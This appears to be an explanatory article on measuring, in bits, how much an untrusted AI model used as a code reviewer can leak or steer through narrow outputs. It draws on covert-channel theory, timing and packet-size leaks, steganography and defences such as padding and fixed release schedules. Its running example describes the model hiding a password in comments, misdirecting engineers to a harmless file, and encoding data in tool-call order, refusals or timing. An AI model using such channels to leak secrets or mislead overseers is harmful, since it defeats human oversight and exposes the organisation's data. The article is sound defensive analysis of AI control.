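# Counting the bits an untrusted model can pass to its overseer

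## The setting and the basic measures of information

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures, in bits, how much information can pass from one part of a system to another. Researchers developed it for ordinary programs that handle secrets. It also suits a newer arrangement, in which an organisation uses a capable AI model it does not trust and lets through only narrow outputs, such as a verdict, a score or a short comment. The number of bits in such an output limits how much information it can carry, and for many outputs a person can calculate that number by hand.

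An untrusted model is a capable AI model that may be pursuing aims its operators do not share. Organisations use such models because they are good at hard work, even though nobody can yet certify what they will do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that could solve difficult open problems, but whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed, so it suspended access and built new tests from those failures. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers in general cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Developers typically have one frontier model monitor another, so the monitor's behaviour cannot be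 guaranteed either. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make a model easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

One compromise is to let the model do as much work as the problem needs but pass very little of that work to the overseer, meaning the trusted software, weaker trusted model or person that receives the output and acts on it. The overseer sees a word or a number instead of, say, ten pages, which leaves almost no room for a persuasive argument or a hidden message. The idea is older than today's models. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) cites Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for the suggestion that a question-answering AI might give only yes or no answers. The same restriction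 limits how much useful information the overseer receives. For example, a yes or no cannot explain a bug.

### Leaking and steering

Even a narrow output can do harm in two ways. It can leak information the model has access to, passing it to a person or program that should not have it. It can also steer the overseer into a decision the overseer would not otherwise have made. Security researchers treat leaks as failures of confidentiality and steering as a failure of integrity.

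Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, made nearly the same distinction for ordinary programs. A borrowed program can harm the customer who runs it by failing to work as advertised, or by passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson noticed that bad work leaves evidence in the form of wrong outputs, while a leak generally leaves no sign. An AI reviewer's bad work leaves less evidence than Lampson supposed, because a wrong approval is only detected once somebody rechecks the work.

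Both worries also apply to AI agents. In the threat model of *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the cloud-hosted model is untrusted and may even cooperate fully with an attacker. The trusted components are a compiler, a software library, a runtime and, optionally, a local model that processes classified content. The framework guards against classified data reaching an unauthorised destination and against untrusted text redirecting the agent into harmful actions.

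Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, studied steering by an Oracle, an AI whose only action is to answer questions. Even if its engineers have sealed every other way out, the Oracle can still affect the world through its answers, for instance by tricking its readers into giving it more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst about its abilities, namely that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release and that the Oracle would find that output.

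Designers of a "low-bandwidth Oracle" restrict its possible outputs to exclude dangerous ones. They either list the allowed answers, in the extreme case just yes and no, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. In one example, the designers consider messages of up to 5 bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could get the 10 bits by asking two Oracles for 5 bits each, though two answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

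The argument works only if the list contains nothing dangerous, and counting the answers can't establish that. "Approve" is a very short message, but it is harmful when a software change hides a flaw. The count does limit how finely the model can steer the overseer. From any given starting point, a channel with N possible outputs can leave its receiver in at most N different states of knowledge. Likewise, it can lead an overseer that follows fixed rules to take at most N different courses of action.

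### Tokens and sampling

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings such as whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows the phrase "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens, three for "tiktoken" and one each for "is", "great" and the exclamation mark. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. The o200k tokenizer, which splits text for GPT-4o and many other OpenAI models, has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, according to Modal's *What is o200k Harmony?* (2025).

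To produce text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software then samples a token, which means picking one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process repeats for each new token. Because of sampling, the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a source of text as a process that chooses one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the earlier choices. He ran such a process by hand. He opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, then opened another page, read until he met that letter again, and took the letter that followed it. A version with whole words produced "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable. Using more of the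 preceding text would have taken too much labour. A language model is the same kind of process, but its probabilities depend on far more of the preceding text.

### Entropy

Shannon wanted a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A loaded coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because most of its throws surprise nobody, and a coin with two heads has none.

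A fractional number of bits makes sense as an average over recorded outcomes. Shannon's example was a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses one digit half the time, two digits a quarter of the time and three digits otherwise, which averages 1.75 digits a letter. No code that allows exact recovery uses fewer digits on average. If the four letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits. In general, with n possible outcomes, entropy is largest when all are equally likely, and then it equals $\log_2 n$.

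So one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can have an entropy of at most $\log_2 200{,}000$, or 17.6 bits. A model would reach that maximum only if every token were equally likely, in which case it would write gibberish. Ordinary language has an entropy well below its maximum. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only regularities over stretches of about eight letters, which means that the structure of the language determines about half of what a person writes. The maximum is still useful because we can apply it without knowing the model's probabilities.

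### Mutual information

Entropy measures surprise, and surprise need not be about anything. If the overseer flips a coin of its own, the result has 1 bit of entropy and carries nothing about what the model has read. What matters for a leak is how much the observation reduces uncertainty about the secret. Call the secret X and the observation Y. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once the receiver has seen Y, and the mutual information is the difference:

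$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

If a secret is a single fair coin flip, the mutual information between it and what the receiver sees is 1 bit when the receiver sees a perfect copy and 0 when the receiver sees something unrelated. Shannon worked out a case in between, in which a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred of them. The line conveys 919 bits of information a second, not the 990 left after subtracting the errors, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. That uncertainty reduces the rate by 81 bits a second. If noise flips half the digits at random, half still arrive correct, but the mutual information is zero because the receiver could have done equally well by tossing coins.

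The same quantity can also be written as $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$. The subtracted term is the surprise left in the output when the input is known, which *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) identifies as the noise. This second form is often more convenient for AI models because it starts with the output, which the overseer can see.

A message conveys no information if the receiver could have worked it out alone. Shannon's example was a machine that computes the digits of π. Its output looks random, but a second machine at the receiving end could compute the same digits, so in principle no channel is needed. Mutual information is also an average, which is a drawback in security work because an output that usually reveals nothing but occasionally reveals the whole secret can have a small average. Security researchers therefore often prefer min-entropy leakage, which is based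 on the chance of guessing the secret in one try.

### Capacity

How much gets through depends on what the sender puts in. A perfect line that carries flips of the loaded coin conveys 0.47 bits a flip, and the same line conveys 1 bit a flip if the coin is fair. A defender who does not know what an untrusted model might want to send needs a figure that covers every case. Capacity is that figure, the largest mutual information over all possible ways of feeding the channel:

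$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The perfect binary line has a capacity of 1 bit per use, and the line with 1% errors has a capacity of 0.919 bits. Shannon proved that a sender with long enough codes can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired, and that no sender can do this at a rate above capacity. For a defender, this means that noise like this lowers the rate at which a model can leak information reliably, but doesn't prevent the leak.

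Without noise, a channel's capacity is the logarithm of the number of different signals it can carry. Shannon's teletype has 32 symbols and so carries 5 bits per symbol. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* applies the same rule to software that uses language models. If the output depends only on the input, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs the software can reach, regardless of how often each occurs. But sampling from a language model adds noise, and analysing the program's code gives no useful information about the distribution of the model's outputs. The paper proposes putting a deterministic filter outside the model to map whatever it writes onto a short list of permitted outputs. Processing cannot add information about the original secret, so the length of the list limits how much information gets through.

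The bound rests on a short chain of inequalities. If a receiver can see at most N different outputs, then

$$I(X;Y) \le H(Y) \le \log_2 N$$

whatever the secret is and however the model behaves. It would be tempting to go lower and give credit for the randomness of sampling, since noise reduces mutual information. But a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step has removed most of that noise by itself. Counting outputs avoids any assumption about this. It does require that N include everything the receiver can observe, and people who build computer systems have known for half a century how hard that is.

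### From the confinement problem to measured leaks

Lampson posed the confinement problem in 1973. A customer wants to run somebody else's program, the "service", on private data, and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking unauthorised access to files is not enough, because the service might store the data until its owner next calls it, or write it to a file the owner can read. It might also vary its load on the machine to send a message that another program can read. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that information theory supplies codes that get the message through reliably as long as the service has any effect on the load.

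Lampson's most instructive example is the bill, which the service's owner has to receive and in which the service can encode data. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's form cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Getting to zero takes much stronger measures. The reviewer's verdict in an AI system also has to be sent, because it is the reason for running the model. Lampson called outputs like the bill legitimate channels, and used "covert channels" only for routes that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine.

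Lampson had a rule that would block both. The customer, or a trusted go-between, determines everything that enters these channels and even computes the bill. The operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program or generating pointless disk activity. Such enforcement can waste a lot of time and computing resources. A customer willing to accept some leakage can reduce that waste by only bounding the capacity of the covert channels, an option Lampson mentioned in a single sentence near the end of his paper.

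Ten years later Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, described a human version. Two prisoners in separate cells may write to each other only through a warden who reads every letter. The warden allows this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged or altered message. The prisoners accept because they want to plan an escape. They must hide the plan in innocent-looking letters and be able to recognise a forgery. Simmons called the hidden route a subliminal channel.

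Hiding a message uses up bits that would otherwise help detect forgeries. Suppose the prisoners' scheme devotes r bits of each message to proving that the message is authentic. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* showed that they can divert a smaller number l of those bits to hidden text, which leaves r − l bits to catch forgeries and does not change the open part of the letter. With 20 bits for authentication, a hidden message of 8 bits leaves 12, and a forger's chance of guessing right rises from about one in a million to one in 4,096. The hidden message sits in a part of the letter where the writer has a free choice and the warden cannot tell one choice from another. The theory of steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking ones, grew out of Simmons's story. A model that writes a comment also has many free choices, but the analogy is incomplete. The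 prisoners write for each other and need the warden only to find their letters harmless, whereas an untrusted model may write to change what its overseer decides as well as to leak information.

Measuring covert channels became routine when governments began to certify secure computers. The American evaluation criteria of the 1980s (the Orange Book) required covert-channel analysis for the higher ratings, and analysts came to treat capacity as the number that mattered for security. The later field of quantitative information flow measures how much information a program leaks. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) follows this tradition in treating a claim about a covert channel as a claim about capacity that needs a number. It also points out that the earlier approach has limits for language models, because they are opaque and random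 and much of their output is open-ended prose. The paper therefore places a monitor on the agent's output and measures how much a set of adversarial encoders can still get past it. The result depends on how good the encoders are. Counting the permitted outputs avoids that dependence, but is practical only where the outputs are few or simple enough to count.

### The running example

A code review has outputs of both kinds. Engineers submit a software change that touches 50 files. An untrusted model reads the change, and its review has four fields:

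- a verdict, which is approve, reject or escalate
- a severity, which is a whole number from 0 to 9
- the number of one file, from 1 to 50
- a comment of up to 200 tokens, from a vocabulary of 200,000

Trusted software merges the change if the verdict is "approve", returns it to its author if it is "reject", and passes it to an engineer if it is "escalate". The severity determines how soon the engineer looks at the change, and the file number shows where to start. Either the engineer or a weaker trusted model reads the comment, which gives the reasons for the verdict.

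A leak might start with a password the model found in one of the files. If people outside the organisation can read the comments, the model could pass them the password in an innocent-looking remark about variable names. Steering doesn't require an outside reader. The model could approve a change that contains a deliberate flaw, or escalate the change and give the number of a harmless file, so that the engineer checks file 12 when the flaw is in file 31. An honest reviewer that had found the flaw would use the same field and the same number of bits to send the engineer to file 31.

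## Listing the senders, the receivers and everything that can be observed

Counting bits starts with listing the channels, because the count covers only those on the list. The four fields of the code review are obvious channels, but the engineer also sees when the review arrives, packet sizes are visible on the network, and a log may show which files the model opened and in what order.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a manual for the American government's security evaluators, describes each covert channel as a variable, the operations that can alter it and the operations that can view it. This is a useful form for an AI model's list too, which would include everything that can vary, how the model could change it and who could notice.

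The receiver depends on the harm. In a leak, it is someone who should not have the secret, such as an outside reader of the comments or another customer on the same hardware. Steering requires no receiver other than the overseer. Gligor treats both as covert-channel problems. In one of his examples, an accounts program that prints cheques contains hostile code. A user with no authority over payments signals to that code through a covert channel to control which cheques it prints, without any secret leaking.

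### Who picks the tokens

In the code review, the untrusted model computes a score for every token and trusted software does the rest. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, set out the two steps. The software first turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. The software then uses a pseudorandom number derived from a seed to pick a token. The same probabilities and seed give the same token, except when small arithmetic differences between runs change the result.

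A model that can set its token scores deliberately can determine the text almost completely, even though it does not control the seed. If one token's score exceeds another's by 10, the first is about 22,000 times as likely at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2 cuts the ratio to about 148, but the model can restore it by doubling its scores. Whether a particular model can do this is an empirical question, and a ceiling on the bits it can pass should assume that it can.

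A secret can also affect a model's tokens when the model has been told to protect it. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN, told it to keep the PIN secret and asked it for lists of random integers, a task unrelated to the PIN. From a single list, an observer with a copy of the model could tell which of four PINs the model had seen, or that it had seen none, 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 73% when the researchers left out matches and near matches to the PIN. Identifying one of five possibilities reveals at most 2.3 bits, while an unknown four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits.

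An attacker who has taken over the server can write any token regardless of the model's probabilities, so each token can carry up to 17.6 bits. The attacker can also delay, pad or drop replies. Rinberg and colleagues studied such an attacker, who hides a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in ordinary replies to an accomplice. They let the accomplice choose the questions, seeds and sampling settings. Their defence relies on fixed-seed replay, rerunning a generation with the same model, input and seed to check that the server sampled honestly.

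Replay doesn't stop an untrusted model that puts its message into its own probabilities, because an honest rerun would produce the same message. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote that excludes models whose intended behaviour includes revealing their weights. They also assume that the attacker has no side channels, such as timing, so a defender who uses replay has to deal with those separately.

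If the organisation stores its reviews and later trains another model on them, that model is a delayed receiver. The sender can vary anything that is stored, and training uses all the records together, so a pattern spread over thousands of reviews can affect that model even if no single review contains anything odd. In the experiments in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model trained only on number sequences took on traits of the model that wrote them, such as a liking for owls.

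### Explicit and implicit flow

Copying a password into a comment is an explicit flow, in which data moves from a secret place to a public one. In an implicit flow, the secret determines which branch a program takes, and an observer can infer something about the secret from that branch. If the reviewer escalates a change only when the password begins with a letter, everyone who sees the verdict learns whether it does. Not escalating also reveals information, because it shows that the password begins with something else.

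Software can control explicit flows by attaching labels to data and checking them before each action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, take this approach in FIDES, a system that decides which actions an AI agent may carry out. The guarantee they prove is explicit secrecy. Take the steps an agent actually went through and call their combined effect on the stored data $g$. Two data stores $d_1$ and $d_2$ look alike to an outsider, written $d_1 =_L d_2$, if they agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

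$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

so that, along this particular path, differences in the secret data cannot produce differences in the public data. The definition ignores what the outsider learns from the choice of path. An adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls, the agent's requests to run other programs, may therefore still infer something. Ruling that out would essentially mean forbidding any tool call that might write public data after one that might read secret data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Timing and the length of network packets are outside their model as well.

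A bit count treats the two kinds of flow the same way, because it depends only on how many outputs the receiver could have seen. But the path has to be on the list, and it can carry a surprising number of bits. If the reviewer opens each of the 50 files once, in an order it chooses, the 50! possible orders can carry 214 bits, enough for a random password of 32 characters. If trusted software supplies all the files in a fixed order, the order carries no information.

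### Errors, lengths and shared hardware

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Orange Book, divides covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one process writes something that another can read, directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of the machine so that another can detect a change in response time.

Error messages make good storage channels. Gligor describes a system that refuses to delete a directory if it contains files, even when the user has no right to know about those files. A program with access to the directory can send that user one bit by creating or removing a file there. On an IBM PS/2, this channel carried about half a bit per second.

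An AI model can do something similar by refusing a task or by writing output that breaks the required format. Suppose the software accepts a valid review on the first, second or third attempt and stops after a third failure. Anyone who can see the number of attempts can distinguish four outcomes, so the retries carry up to 2 bits. It is safer to hide the number of attempts and turn every failure into a review that the format already allows, such as "escalate" with a fixed severity, file number and comment. A failure then adds no new output to the count.

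Length differs from the other observables because the information it adds depends on the observer. The engineer who reads the comment already knows its length, so length adds nothing to that count. An eavesdropper who sees only encrypted traffic may learn only the length. A comment of 0 to 200 tokens has 201 possible lengths, or 7.7 bits.

Encryption does not remove this leak, because an encrypted message is normally as long as the original plus a constant. Many services also send replies a few tokens at a time, so the sizes and timing of the packets depend on the text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on such traffic from 28 models to distinguish questions about whether money laundering is legal from more than 11,000 unrelated ones. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a combined measure of precision and recall. They projected that if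 only one conversation in about 10,000 was on the topic, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of those conversations on 17 models without a false alarm. Random padding, sending tokens in batches and injecting extra packets all reduced the leak, but none eliminated it.

A code reviewer can avoid much of this because nobody needs to read its review as it is being written. Software can hold the review until it is complete, then send it as one message padded to the size of the longest permitted review. Padding every review to the same size hides its length completely, which is better than the partial hiding that random padding provides.

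Other programs on the same machine may also be receivers. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured a leak between customers using separate GPUs (the chips that run AI models) in one server. The GPUs share the server's main memory, so one customer's traffic can slow the other's. Two cooperating customers could communicate at 20 bits a second with almost no errors. Without the other customer's cooperation, an observer could estimate the length of a language model's replies almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). Where refusals were consistently shorter than answers, the observer could also tell whether the model had refused, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955 (guessing scores 0.5).

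The full analysis failed on about a third of fresh runs, and the researchers could not detect a leak in a production serving system whose memory traffic came in bursts. Putting customers on separate memory controllers, or evening out the pattern of memory use, reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance. Reaching 20 bits a second also required a cooperating program on the other chip, which an attacker who controls the server would have but a model that only produces tokens would not. Such a model can still decide how much to write and whether to refuse, which are the two things the observer recovered without such a program.

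### Reading the model's activations

Some trusted components read the model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. Rinberg and colleagues describe several verification methods that compare activations from the original run with those from a rerun, sometimes after compressing them into a short fingerprint. Other monitors might search the activations for signs of deception.

This channel is far wider than text. Suppose that one layer of a model represents each token with 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each. Its raw width is

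$$8{,}192 \times 16 = 131{,}072 \text{ bits per token}$$

or about 7,400 times the 17.6 bits of a text token. A component that reads 80 such layers receives up to 10.5 million bits per token. The raw width overstates what a model can send, because the model can't set each number independently, but a defender who wants to use a lower figure has to show which combinations are out of reach.

The number of bits in the activations matters most if the receiver is complicated. A fixed detector may read all 131,072 bits but pass on only an alarm or no alarm, which adds 1 bit to what the rest of the system sees. If a trusted language model takes the activations as input, the untrusted model can use all 131,072 bits to send it information. Draft reasoning that a monitor reads also belongs on the list because the untrusted model can send information through it, though only as much as text can carry.

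### How much leakage governments tolerated

Removing every covert channel can be expensive, and the Orange Book accepts that some will remain. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a rate above 100 bits a second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a system that leaked as fast as a common device could print did not seem secure. It treats channels below 1 bit a second as acceptable in most applications. It also requires the system, where possible, to be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

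By those standards, the 20 bits a second that Song and colleagues measured is well above the acceptable rate, though not "high". At that rate, a 64-bit encryption key would take 3.2 seconds to transmit.

Gligor found the justification for the lower limits unsatisfying and argued that the limits should depend on the secret. At 0.1 bits a second, a 64-bit key leaks in under 11 minutes. For a key used for an eight-hour session, he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits a second. For a collection of 10,000 satellite images, he thought even 10,000 bits a second might be tolerable, since an hour of leaking would give away less than 0.2% of the images. He also warned that a sender can use several channels at once, so rating each one separately understates the total.

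Rates per second suit a program that runs continuously, but they can make an AI reviewer look safer than it is. Suppose the reviewer handles one change every ten minutes and leaks one bit each time. That is less than 0.002 bits per second, which meets even Gligor's stricter limit, yet the reviewer would leak a 64-bit key in under 11 hours. A better measure is the number of bits leaked per review multiplied by the number of reviews for which the secret stays useful.

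### Releasing outputs on a schedule

The number of bits that response time can carry has no natural limit, because a more precise clock distinguishes more values. If a review can take up to 300 seconds and the observer can measure to the nearest second, its timing can carry about 8.2 bits. Measuring to the nearest millisecond raises that to about 18.2 bits.

One remedy is to add noise. Gligor reports that randomising the clocks that programs can read reduced one VAX system's performance by only 5 to 6%. But noise only lowers the rate of a leak and doesn't limit the total. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) instead proposed a mitigator, a component between the system and the outside world that delays each output so that its timing contains only a bounded amount of information. The designer can choose any bound, but a tight one reduces performance.

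Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended the method to services that answer requests. The mitigator predicts how long an answer will take and releases it at the predicted time, even if it was ready earlier. As long as the predictions hold, the timing tells an observer almost nothing. When an answer is late, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule, for example by doubling the predicted time. The leakage in bits is at most

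$$\log_2(M+1) \times \big((R-1)(l+1) + \log_2(T_w+1) + 1\big)$$

where M is the number of requests, R the number of request types, l the number of late answers each type may have before it shares in a common penalty, and $T_w$ the longest time an answer can take. The first factor is roughly the information in knowing which request was late. The second limits how often that can happen, and it stays small because a time that keeps doubling soon reaches the maximum.

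The bound is 92 bits for 1,000 code reviews of a single type, if each takes at most 300 seconds and the predictions start at one second and double. Without a schedule, an observer with a one-second clock could receive up to about 8,200 bits. In a test on real web pages, Zhang and colleagues kept the bound below 850 bits for 100,000 requests while adding about 30% to the loading time. A stricter setting, which treated all requests to the same host alike, almost tripled the loading time.

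A small total leak can still expose a particular secret. Wei, Harris and colleagues criticised both predictive mitigation and randomised clocks because some secret inputs get much worse protection than others, and nobody can predict which. This can happen even when the bound holds. If only one password in a million makes the program run late, a late answer identifies that password, although the program's timing reveals very little on average.

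Where speed is unimportant, a simpler schedule avoids this tail. The software releases every review exactly ten minutes after the engineer submits the change, and sends the standard "escalate" review if the model hasn't finished, so the timing carries no information. The drawback is that a review that took 20 seconds also waits ten minutes.

### The channel list for the code review

The organisation in the running example hosts the model on its own server, and trusted software samples the tokens. An attacker who took over that server could choose every token and bypass any control in the table that runs on it. The controls on timing, failures and message size therefore belong on a separate machine.

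| What can vary | How the model can alter it | Who might see it | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Chooses one of three | Merging software, engineer, author of the change | Counts it |
| Severity | Chooses a number from 0 to 9 | Engineer | Counts it |
| File number | Chooses a number from 1 to 50 | Engineer | Counts it |
| Comment, including its length | Chooses up to 200 tokens | Engineer or weaker trusted model, perhaps outside readers | Counts it |
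| Response time | Writes more or less | Anyone who sees the review arrive | Releases every review after ten minutes |
| Packet sizes and gaps | Writes longer or shorter text | Network eavesdroppers | Sends one message of constant size |
| Refusals, errors and retries | Declines the task or breaks the format | Software, readers of its logs | Hides the attempts and sends the standard "escalate" review |
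| Order of tool calls | Opens files in a chosen order | Readers of the tool logs | Supplies all files in a fixed order |
| Memory and compute | Writes more or less | Other programs on the machine | Gives the model a machine of its own |
| Activations and draft reasoning | Changes its internal computation or its drafts | Any monitor that reads them | Lets no component read them, or counts them separately |
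| Stored reviews | Varies any of the four fields | A model trained on them later | Keeps them out of training data, or counts the whole collection |

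## Choosing a measure of leakage

Four rows of the channel list end in "counts it", but the list doesn't specify what the count should guarantee. A defender might want to know how much an output reduces the receiver's uncertainty on average, how much it raises the chance of guessing a password, or how much it improves the receiver's results at some other task. These questions have different answers, and the most familiar measure, mutual information, can be low even when an output makes a password much easier to guess.

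### Where the average misleads

In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) made the point with two small programs that each read a secret and produce a public output. Suppose the secret is a 64-bit number and all values are equally likely.

- The one-in-eight program outputs the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1.
- The last-nine program always outputs the last nine binary digits of the secret.

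Neither program uses randomness, so the mutual information between secret and output is just the entropy of the output. The last-nine program has 512 equally likely outputs, which gives 9 bits. The one-in-eight program outputs 1 with probability 7/8, and each of the $2^{61}$ multiples of 8 with probability $2^{-64}$, so its entropy is

$$H(Y) = \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{7} + 2^{61}\cdot 2^{-64}\cdot 64 \approx 0.17 + 8 = 8.17 \text{ bits}$$

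By this measure the one-in-eight program is slightly safer, even though it reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the last-nine program leaves $2^{55}$ candidates and a one-in-36-quadrillion chance of guessing right. Mutual information is an average, so it combines the loss of all 64 bits an eighth of the time with almost no loss the rest of the time.

One might hope to convert the average back into a guarantee about guessing. The standard tool is Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum probability that the observer guesses wrong:

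$$P_{\text{error}} \ge \frac{H(X \mid Y) - 1}{\log_2(|X| - 1)}$$

Here |X| is the number of possible secrets. The inequality gives at least 0.857 for the one-in-eight program, where the true figure is 0.875, and at least 0.844 for the last-nine program, where the true figure is almost exactly 1. Fano's bound is therefore nearly tight for the dangerous one-in-eight program but almost useless for the safe last-nine program. Smith used the dangerous program to show that the bound cannot be improved much in general.

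The average number of guesses needed to find the secret is also a poor measure, because it can stay high even when an observer has a substantial chance of guessing right the first time. Without any output, an observer needs about 9 quintillion guesses on average. With the one-in-eight program, the observer needs just one guess an eighth of the time, but the average falls only to about 7 quintillion because the observer still has to search the rest of the time.

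### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's remedy was to define leakage directly in terms of the chance of guessing right. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its likeliest value, which is the best an observer can do in one try. After seeing an output, the observer picks whichever secret is now likeliest. Averaged over outputs, the chance of success is the sum on the right:

$$V(X) = \max_x p(x), \qquad V(X \mid Y) = \sum_y \max_x p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

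Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the output raises this chance:

$$L = \log_2 \frac{V(X \mid Y)}{V(X)}$$

The last-nine program still leaks 9 bits, but the one-in-eight program now leaks 61, because it raises the chance of a correct guess from $2^{-64}$ to 1/8. Smith defended using a single guess as the test by pointing out that m guesses succeed at most m times as often as one, so if a practical number of guesses is dangerous, the chance of success with one guess can't be negligible.

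The measure also suits experiments. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' PIN experiment, the observer's success rate rose from 20% to 77.2%. That is a factor of 3.86, or 1.95 bits of leakage out of a possible 2.32. A better observer might have extracted more, so 1.95 is a lower estimate.

The formula depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities that the receiver assigns to each possible secret before seeing the output. A defender rarely knows them. To remove the prior, replace $p(x)$ inside the sum by its largest value, which can only make the sum bigger:

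$$\sum_y \max_x p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \;\le\; \max_x p(x) \cdot \sum_y \max_x p(y \mid x)$$

Dividing both sides by $V(X)$ leaves a limit that no longer mentions the prior. If all secrets are equally likely, the two sides are equal, so the limit is also attainable. This gives the min-entropy version of capacity:

$$C = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x p(y \mid x)$$

In words, for each output, find the largest probability that any secret gives it, add these up and take the logarithm.

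The rule for counting outputs follows directly. No probability exceeds 1, so with N possible outputs the sum is at most N and the leakage is at most $\log_2 N$ bits. In a deterministic channel, the secret fixes the output, so every possible output has probability 1 for some secret. The sum is therefore exactly N, and the capacity is exactly $\log_2 N$ bits.

The rule applies, for example, to an election in which six people each vote for one of two candidates, every combination of ballots is equally likely, and officials publish only one candidate's total. There are 64 possible sets of ballots and seven possible totals. By Smith's formula, the chance of guessing every ballot is 1/64 before the announcement and 7/64 after it, which is seven times as high.

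Noise lowers the sum. For the binary line that flips 1% of its digits, each of the two outputs has a largest probability of 0.99, so the sum is 1.98 and the min-entropy capacity is $\log_2 1.98$, or 0.986 bits. Its Shannon capacity is 0.919 bits. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, note that min-entropy capacity is never smaller than Shannon capacity and that the two are equal for deterministic channels. A defender who counts outputs therefore doesn't have to choose between the two measures.

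### What the receiver stands to gain

Min-entropy leakage also fails to distinguish some programs that pose different threats, as Smith pointed out. An all-but-three program always outputs everything except the last three binary digits of the secret. Like the one-in-eight program, it leaks 61 bits (to within a negligible fraction) and gives an attacker a 1/8 chance of guessing correctly. An attacker with eight tries would much prefer the all-but-three program, but if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the attacker would prefer the one-in-eight program, because its output shows whether the guess is certain.

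A gain function describes such differences. It is a table that gives, for each action w the receiver could take and each possible secret x, what that action is worth, written $g(w,x)$. Before any output arrives, the receiver picks the action with the best expected value:

$$V_g(X) = \max_w \sum_x p(x)\,g(w,x)$$

After an output, the receiver picks the best action for that output:

$$V_g(X \mid Y) = \sum_y \max_w \sum_x p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,g(w,x)$$

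The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between them. If the actions are guesses worth 1 when right and 0 when wrong, this is min-entropy leakage again. Other tables can reward a guess that is nearly right, a guess at part of the secret, or a list of several guesses. The three programs then come apart:

| | One-in-eight | Last-nine | All-but-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits | 61 bits |
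| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits | 61 bits |
| Chance of success with one guess | 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion | 1 in 8 |
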